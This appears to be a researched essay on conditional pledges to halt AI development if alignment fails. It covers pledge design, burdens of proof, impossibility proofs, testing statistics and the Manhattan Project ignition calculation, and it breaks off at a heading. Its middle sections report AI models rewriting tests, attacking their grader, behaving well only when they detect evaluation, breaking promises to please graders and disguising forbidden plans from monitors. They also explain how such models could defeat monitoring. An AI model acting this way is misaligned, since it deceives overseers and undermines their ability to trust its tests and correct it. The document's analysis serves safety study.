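# Promises to halt AI research if alignment cannot be guaranteed, and what nuclear decisions teach about them

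## What it means to promise a halt if alignment fails

A conditional moratorium is a commitment to stop a kind of work if, or until, a stated condition is met. In artificial intelligence (AI), the work is developing superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The condition concerns alignment, roughly the fit between what such a system does and what people want from it. AI companies have promised such halts, and researchers and campaigners have proposed laws and treaties that would impose them. These commitments differ widely in what would trigger a halt and who could enforce it, and some specify neither.

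Many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. Value alignment means making a system's aims and conduct fit what humans intend and value. Developers cannot write the right aims directly into a modern AI model, because they do not program its behavior line by line. They have the model attempt tasks many times and adjust it toward whatever earned a high score. Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software and scores each repair by running tests. The model can earn a high score by repairing the software or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. If it learns to rewrite the tests, it has a misaligned aim, and the company cannot detect this from the scores.

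Real systems have done similar things. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, which Amodei attributes to the agents' limited abilities rather than their aims. The worry about superintelligence is that human checking would fail just when AI systems became highly capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

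Anyone who promises to halt capability research while safety research goes on has to distinguish the two. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more able, as opposed to safer. Anthropic includes in it anything that makes models generally better at tasks, including work that makes them cheaper to run. It treats the search for training methods that make models more honest and harmless, and the study of whether those methods work, as separate. Some work is hard to classify. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made chatbots worth paying for, and researchers still disagree about whether it was safety or capability research.

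### Pausing now and pausing later

The best-known call for a halt set no condition for starting it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading developer stopped.

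An unconditional pause of this sort starts on a set date, whatever anyone has found out about the systems, while a conditional pause starts only after a particular finding. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the most common version, in which a model that reaches a given capability must have given safeguards, and the developer delays its work if they are not ready. In the paper's main example, the model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that users could not get such advice from the model and that terrorists could not steal it. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep a copy. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same text. The doubters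 expect the commitment to require little of them beyond testing.

Defenders of waiting also argue that researchers can learn more about safety from stronger models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods hold up as models grow. Any convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from large models. Discussing the 2023 letter, Amodei argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas the models of 2026 offer plenty to learn from. Davidson, commenting on a proposal for an international pause, guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help solve the problems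 it was meant to buy time for, and preferred one in two years to one now. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) takes this argument furthest, proposing that if the world has failed to agree on a global pause, the safety-minded companies in front should use up their lead at the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence.

There is always a stronger model to learn from, so this argument justifies delaying a halt at every date until it is too late to stop. A conditional pledge avoids this problem only if its condition is definite enough to end the delay. Critics quoted in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* go further and call the whole argument an excuse to build powerful systems for profit and status. The companies that make the argument do sell the models, but that does not make it false.

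Waiting may also make a later halt impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how events and changes in AI development could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Companies may not find a conditional promise easier to make, either. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that such a promise commits them to act later on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about how rivals will respond, which companies seldom do.

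### The six parts of a pledge

A pledge to halt has six parts: a trigger, a burden of proof, a decider, a scope, a sanction and an exit condition. An invented example from an imaginary company, Northgate, contains all of them:

> If outside testers show that a Northgate model conceals its abilities in more than 1% of tests, Northgate will halt every training run larger than any it has completed. A panel of five scientists whom Northgate does not employ will rule on the testers' finding within thirty days. If Northgate breaks the halt, it forfeits two billion dollars that a bank holds for this purpose. Training may resume once Northgate convinces the panel that its next model will not conceal its abilities.

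Real statements are usually less detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause, believes that safe AI is possible, and promises in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The table compares that sentence and the 2023 letter with the invented pledge.

| Part | Northgate (invented) | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Amodei, November 2026 |
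|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what starts the halt | Concealment in more than 1 test in 100 | None; the halt starts at once | Loss of the belief that safe AI is possible |
| Burden of proof: who must show what | Testers must show concealment | New protocols must ensure safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Unspecified |
| Decider: who rules on it | Five outside scientists | The laboratories, or governments if they delay | Anthropic, by implication |
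| Scope: what work stops | Training runs larger than any so far | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Unspecified |
| Sanction: what a breach costs | Two billion dollars | A government moratorium if no quick pause follows | Unspecified |
| Exit condition: what ends the halt | The panel accepts Northgate's case | At least six months pass | Unspecified |

Even a complete pledge can be weak. If Northgate expects to earn ten billion dollars by finishing its next model first, it could just pay the forfeit and continue. The trigger depends on tests, and a test can miss an ability that a different prompt or better tools would bring out. Karnofsky therefore proposes starting the halt when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before anyone has clearly demonstrated it. The scope of Northgate's pledge also has a gap, because the company could keep improving its models through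 cleverer methods without starting a larger training run.

People who draft promises to halt AI research tend to neglect the conditions for resuming it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks green-lighting is harder to design, especially between countries, because the people who approve a step may need to see algorithms that each side wants to keep secret. He also doubts that one long pause would solve the problem for good, and would prefer rules that apply afresh at each new level of capability.

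### Two burdens of proof

Promises to halt AI research can differ in where they place the burden of proof. One kind stops work only if someone shows that it is unsafe, and the other stops work until someone shows that it is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because work then continues under the first kind and stops under the second.

Northgate's limit is one test in a hundred. If testers run 300 tests and catch the model concealing its abilities in four, the observed rate is 1.3 percent, but with so few cases the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 3.4 percent. Under a danger rule, which lets Northgate work until someone proves danger, the work continues because the testers can't show that the rate is above 1 percent. Under a safety rule, which requires a halt until Northgate proves safety, the work stops because the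 company can't show that the rate is below 1 percent. In general, when the evidence confines a risk to a range from *l* to *u* and the limit is *t*, the danger rule halts work only if *l* > *t*, while the safety rule permits work only if *u* < *t*. Whenever *t* lies between *l* and *u*, the two rules lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

The two rules are more likely to agree when there is more data. With 80 cases of concealment in 6,000 tests, the observed rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 1.1 to 1.7 percent and both rules stop the work. Nobody can run 6,000 trials of whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, so on that question the interval stays wide, and whether work stops depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. The choice of rule also affects how much testing gets done, because a developer gains from running few tests under the danger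 rule but has a reason to run many under the safety rule.

Both rules have defenders. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a contribution to a 2023 debate on pausing AI, argues that societies do not pause most new technologies, so those who want a moratorium must make the case for it. Anthropic leaned the other way that year. It wrote that alignment might prove essentially unsolvable and that such a world might look safe until very powerful systems existed, so developers should assume they may be in that world until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a halt until safety is proven. Northgate's pledge uses both rules, since the testers must prove danger to start the halt and the company must prove safety to end it.

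A rule that required mathematical proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban. The usual substitute is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a set level. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is the most reassuring, but it is hardest to make for a superintelligence. The fourth leaves open how to establish that the advisers are credible.

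Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that a system meets clear safety standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. But Carlsmith also warns against requiring near certainty, because during a halt people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure, at roughly 0.75 percent of the population a year, and civilization still faces a risk of other catastrophes that Carlsmith puts at 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily do that for some years, though maybe not for decades. Requiring formal proof before ending a halt could keep it in force long after it had stopped adding much safety.

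### Who can enforce a promise

How strongly a promise to halt binds a developer depends on who can act if the developer breaks it. A company's public promise does not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to enforce it. Employees can resign and customers can leave, but the company can also rewrite the promise. A contract lets the other party go to court, but that party can also agree to waive the term, so much depends on who it is. An investor who profits from continued work has a financial reason not to enforce a promise to stop it.

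Regulators and courts can enforce a law whether or not the company still agrees with it. Karnofsky hopes that companies will try out if-then commitments and that regulators will later enforce them. But a national law applies only within the country's borders, and foreign rivals are the standard reason for not halting alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. A treaty can cover several countries, but there is no world government to enforce it, so the parties have to enforce it on one another through inspections, trade restrictions and threats. Carlsmith doubts that a world government would be desirable even if it lowered the risk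 from AI.

### The nuclear comparison

People in the AI industry already draw on nuclear history. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who likened the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway chain reaction, and reports that another compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Three nuclear decisions bear on the parts of a pledge. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and destroy life on Earth, which bears on the burden of proof and who may declare a danger small enough. From 1958 to 1961, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a binding treaty, so their moratorium is a test of sanctions, verification and exit conditions among rivals.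 Launch authority, the power to order a nuclear strike, is the hardest test of the decider and the trigger, because a leader may have only minutes to judge a warning that could be false.

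## What would show that alignment cannot be guaranteed

A promise to halt if alignment cannot be guaranteed needs a trigger that people can recognize. Mathematicians might prove that nobody can align a superintelligence. Engineers might try one method after another and see each fail. Or a company might want to start building and still have no good evidence that its methods work. Only the proof would show that alignment is impossible, but any of these findings could be a reason to stop. A pledge that does not specify a trigger makes a dispute likely just when people have to decide whether to halt.

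A company that waits for proof that alignment cannot be guaranteed will almost never have to stop its research. The failure of every known method would not be proof, because a method no one has thought of yet might work. A mathematical proof could rule out all methods at once, but it would require an exact definition of alignment, and no one has an exact definition of what humans value.

Repeated failure is easier to observe, and a pledge can define it in advance. For example, a company might promise to halt if three successive models deceive their testers after safety training. Without a set number, the company can treat each failure as a lesson for the next attempt, sometimes rightly. Lack of evidence that alignment works is the easiest to establish, because research starts without any. A rule that requires evidence of safety would therefore stop work on superintelligence today, while a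 rule that requires evidence of danger would let developers continue through what Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests neither confirm a danger nor rule it out.

### The argument from the halting problem

Some computer scientists think a proof of impossibility already exists. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) derives one from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can give the right answer in every case. If a program that always predicted correctly existed, a programmer could write a second program that ran this predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

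Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is at least as hard:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and any input and always works out, in finite time, whether running them will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can harm nobody, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program reaches the harmful act only if *T* stops. It therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
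4. Run the checker on the new program. If the answer is "harmful", *T* halts, and if the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever. The checker has solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

The proof is sound, and the result also holds for properties other than harm. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given property of behavior, if some programs have it and others lack it. Alignment is such a property under any definition precise enough to check. A pledge to halt research on proof that nobody can check arbitrary programs for alignment would therefore have taken effect in 1953.

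The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker could still approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs, so it would not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires the control to stop harmful programs and allow all others. Someone who fears extinction might accept losing those harmless programs. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet engineers still verify particular programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that methods for restricted kinds of program cannot help with a superintelligence, because it would be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is an assumption about how people would build a superintelligence, and it does not follow from the theorem.

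In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should design systems from the start so that their alignment can be proved. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so each run always stops. Its input also has a fixed length, so in principle an engineer could try every input and check each output. In practice there are too many inputs to try. A prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take 2<sup>800</sup> forms, which is more than 10<sup>240</sup>. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a second program, the judge, which checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system cannot produce an output the judge rejects, whatever the network has learned.

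Agents complicate this because they run a network in a loop until it signals that the task is complete, which may never happen, so the halting problem applies again. Melo and colleagues would force a stop, either with a counter that limits the number of steps or with a penalty that grows over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the program that checks for harmful outputs, including those whose harm appears only months later or only in combination with others. Melo and colleagues identify writing this program as the main difficulty, and they add that ensuring a system halts makes its alignment checkable but does not make it aligned. For a superintelligence, the program would have to detect harm in plans that the best human experts might not understand. So the reply refutes the claim that provable alignment is impossible, but almost none of the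 work of achieving it has been done.

Not everyone who accepts an impossibility proof wants to halt. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of mathematics to prove that perfect alignment of sufficiently general systems is impossible. They propose "managed misalignment", in which many AI agents with different aims keep any one of them from dominating. To test the idea, they ran ten ethical debates among language models, with contrarian participants to disrupt agreement, and found that openly available models changed their opinions far more often than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily chatbots change position in a debate, but it gives little reason to expect that rival superintelligences would restrain one another.

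### How many clean tests are enough

Without a proof, developers have to rely on testing, and statistics limits what a clean record can show. Suppose that a model does something catastrophic in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

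(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

If we take logarithms and use ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, we get *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three hundred clean tests show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need three million clean tests. If one test fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, so they need about 4.7 million tests.

If each test is a task that takes an agent a day, three million tests would take about 8,200 years of running time, though a company could run many copies at once. A failure rate of one in a million is also not a demanding standard for a popular product, because a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day.

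The calculation also depends on assumptions that often fail in AI testing, including that the tests are independent. If testers write ten versions of each of 1,000 scenarios, but the model always responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 10,000 tests count as only 1,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in a thousand involves a situation the testers never thought of, and the model always fails in it. Three million tests without a failure would give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, when the true rate is one in a thousand. For superintelligence, the tests would miss the most important situation, in which the system could actually take power, because nobody can stage it realistically or try it out safely.

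Test statistics are most misleading when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real uses but detects 999 out of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 100,000. A tester who runs 30,000 tests has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures and, with no failures, would report an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times below the true rate. More tests of the same kind help slowly, and the tester cannot know how many are needed.

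Testers have begun to measure this ability directly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell such an evaluation from real deployment, and whether they tended to try.

### Good behavior aimed at the grader

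A model can also pass tests for the wrong reason without hiding anything. It may have learned to seek high scores from the grader, the program that evaluates it in training. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one act identically whenever the grader rewards the right behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers made copies of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. At each stage, they trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a programming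 task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

A late stage of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that wanted honesty. For an early stage, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Before seeing any documents, the late model already broke the promise about as often as it did with the documents about finishing the task, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

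The team checked whether later models were simply better at absorbing invented documents. It repeated the experiment with trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and gave different authorities conflicting preferences. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during training, while the balance among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The method also identified two models that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests. One shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The other shifted much less, by 15 points against 2.

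These findings weaken the evidence from tests more than a shortage of trials does. If an aligned model and a reward-seeking one would both pass every test, then even three million passes don't change the odds of which one is being tested. Testers can tell the two apart only with experiments on which they would behave differently. Højmark and colleagues had to train the grader's preferences into the models because the simpler approach of stating them in the prompt could fail. Some models recognized the prompt as a test and chose the answer they expected an evaluator to want.

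The study has clear limits as a trigger for a halt. It covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the models had not gone through the safety training that a company would apply before release. It also provides better evidence of danger than of safety. A large gap suggests reward-seeking, but a small one may only mean that the documents did not influence the model enough, and Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts before their documents worked reliably.

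### Whether developers or regulators must produce the evidence

Tests for dangerous abilities raise a different problem, because passing is the bad result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a disagreement about what such tests can prove. Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes on AI evaluation, points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A chatbot may answer exam questions about viruses correctly and still be unable to guide a novice through making one, since laboratory work also takes skills that a written test does not measure.

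Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public that a pause was justified, and suggests starting from that aim when designing them. One such test could be a randomized trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. Trials like this are slow, and the company may have released a stronger model by the time one finishes. If 10 percent of novices can complete a harmless stand-in task unaided and 20 percent can do so with the model, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

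Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a proposed treaty on dangerous AI, would require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries, rather than require governments to prove danger. Ideally, a developer would show that it understood how its system reached conclusions. But according to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil concede that no developer can do this yet, and they would instead accept broader assessments of whether risks stay below set levels.

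Righetti's point is right about the tests in use, and it explains why a halt that depends on proof of danger would tend to come late. But it does not settle who should bear the burden of proof, and requiring proof of safety has problems too. If no one can yet supply the evidence that Miotti and Wasil want, a strict version of their rule would halt development now, while a lenient one would accept the same imperfect tests. Righetti's claim that failing a test indicates safety also holds only if the model was trying to pass and the testers knew how to bring out its best work.

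Safety cases are the main attempt to organize such evidence, one possible harm at a time. Unlike a collection of test results, they can combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose a model attempts no sabotage in 30,000 tests, and a monitoring program catches all 300 acts of sabotage that testers stage. By the 3/*n* rule, the model attempts sabotage in at most one use in 10,000, and the monitor misses at most one attempt in 100. Multiplying these bounds gives at most one undetected act in a million uses, with a joint confidence of at least 90 percent, from about 30,000 tests instead of three million.

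The multiplication is valid only if real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. A capable model might attempt sabotage only when it expected the monitor to miss it, which would make the second factor close to one. Reviewers of a safety case spend much of their effort looking for dependencies like this. Anyone estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, which some researchers call the Compton constant, faces similar difficulties.

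Safety cases are still at an early stage. In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues could cite only one outline from the UK institute, for an argument that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers lose that kind of argument as models improve. They could instead argue that a system is trustworthy, but reward-seeking undermines much of the behavioral evidence for that. The UK institute itself has cautioned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and researchers hope eventually to rely on mathematical models and formal proofs.

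### Automated alignment research

AI systems might produce the evidence if people cannot do so in time. They could also show that alignment methods do not keep failing, which would count against a halt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, devised a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one set of tests entirely secret from them.

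For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on the secret tests, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

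In a more ambitious trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use each generation of models to align the next.

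A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and the rate could be very different for agents that were.

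The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault with few resources once they have a reliable way to measure it, which counts against any claim that alignment methods have failed in every case. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has learned to measure, which are the ones a halt is mainly supposed to guard against. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased. The secret tests guard against a method that fits only the known benchmarks, but they would not expose a model that had learned to please graders in general.

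Where no benchmark exists, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. Safety researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Models then had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. Random guessing would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs it would score between about 40 and 60 percent in nineteen trials out of twenty, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so being good at carrying out tasks had not visibly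 made them good at judging research.

The figures for human agreement matter at least as much for a pledge to halt, since most pledges would leave the decision to people. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent after they discussed their judgments and dropped the ones they were unsure of. Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent only by limiting the comparison to pairs with a wide gap in scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work.

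*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists an expert council's approval among the possible conditions for relaxing a treaty. The TASTE figures give a rough idea of how such a council might vote, although they come from choosing between research proposals, and reviewers ruling on a safety case would have results in front of them and more time. If five experts judged independently, and each matched the agreed answer 77 percent of the time, a majority would match it in about 92 percent of cases, but all five would agree in only about 27 percent. A pledge that let work resume on a majority vote would therefore have very different results from one that required unanimity, even with the same experts and evidence.

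## The Manhattan Project's check on igniting the atmosphere

Physicists could not test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because ignition would have killed everyone, so they had to settle the question by calculation before the first explosion in July 1945. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, reportedly set a limit on the calculated risk above which he would have stopped the work. This is the closest precedent for a promise to halt AI research if alignment cannot be guaranteed, but popular accounts often get Compton's number wrong, and some misdate the physicists' safety report.

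### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He then asked whether that heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause another, the reaction could spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described these events in a 1991 interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

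Compton and Oppenheimer talked at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later recalled that they concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Meanwhile, Bethe found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse, because their positive charges repel each other. He also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his answer. At Los Alamos, Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail, and Konopinski reached the same conclusion.

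The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. The evening before, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe, who said that ignition never crossed his mind that morning, was worried that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. But James Conant, one of the project's overseers, recalled that the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had ignited (quoted in Bess, 2022, *Planet in Peril*).

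The team could still have stopped the test in its last seconds, but only for a technical fault. Donald Hornig, a 25-year-old chemist, watched a dial with his hand on a switch, ready to cut the firing circuit if the needle flickered.

### Energy lost against energy gained

The physicists' best-known safety argument dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, when Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed a secret report, LA-602. The government declassified it in the 1970s. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation.

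If a bomb heats a ball of air to an enormous temperature, some of the nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and the fragments heat the nuclei around them. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

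Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, two nuclei fused whenever they touched, and every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of the most dangerous likely outcome. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, was large at moderate temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

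A safety factor of 1.6 is thin when everyone's life depends on it, but no bomb could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature a bomb would actually produce at a few million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, or the fragments would fly out of it before giving up their energy. By the report's figures, it would need a radius of about 57 meters, and heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb fuel. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, according to Carr's *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). In a larger fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, raising the safety factor further.

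The report's conclusion is less certain than its opening. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. They asked for more research, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

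### What the physicists knew in July 1945

Before the test, the project had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's calculations, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it is hard to establish how closely its reasoning matched LA-602's. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, writes that Bethe and Konopinski had demonstrated that ignition could not happen. But Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on how often nuclei fuse.

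The participants' statements grew firmer with time. Time reported that soon after the war Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and by 1976 he was calling it impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. Still, his letter is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing remained uncertain in July.

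Physicists made the missing measurements in the 1950s, using an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another. They found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 2,000 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

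The decision to go ahead was sound, and the reasoning available in July 1945 supported it. But a few insiders had done that reasoning in secret, and they had not yet measured the number it most depended on.

### Compton's limit

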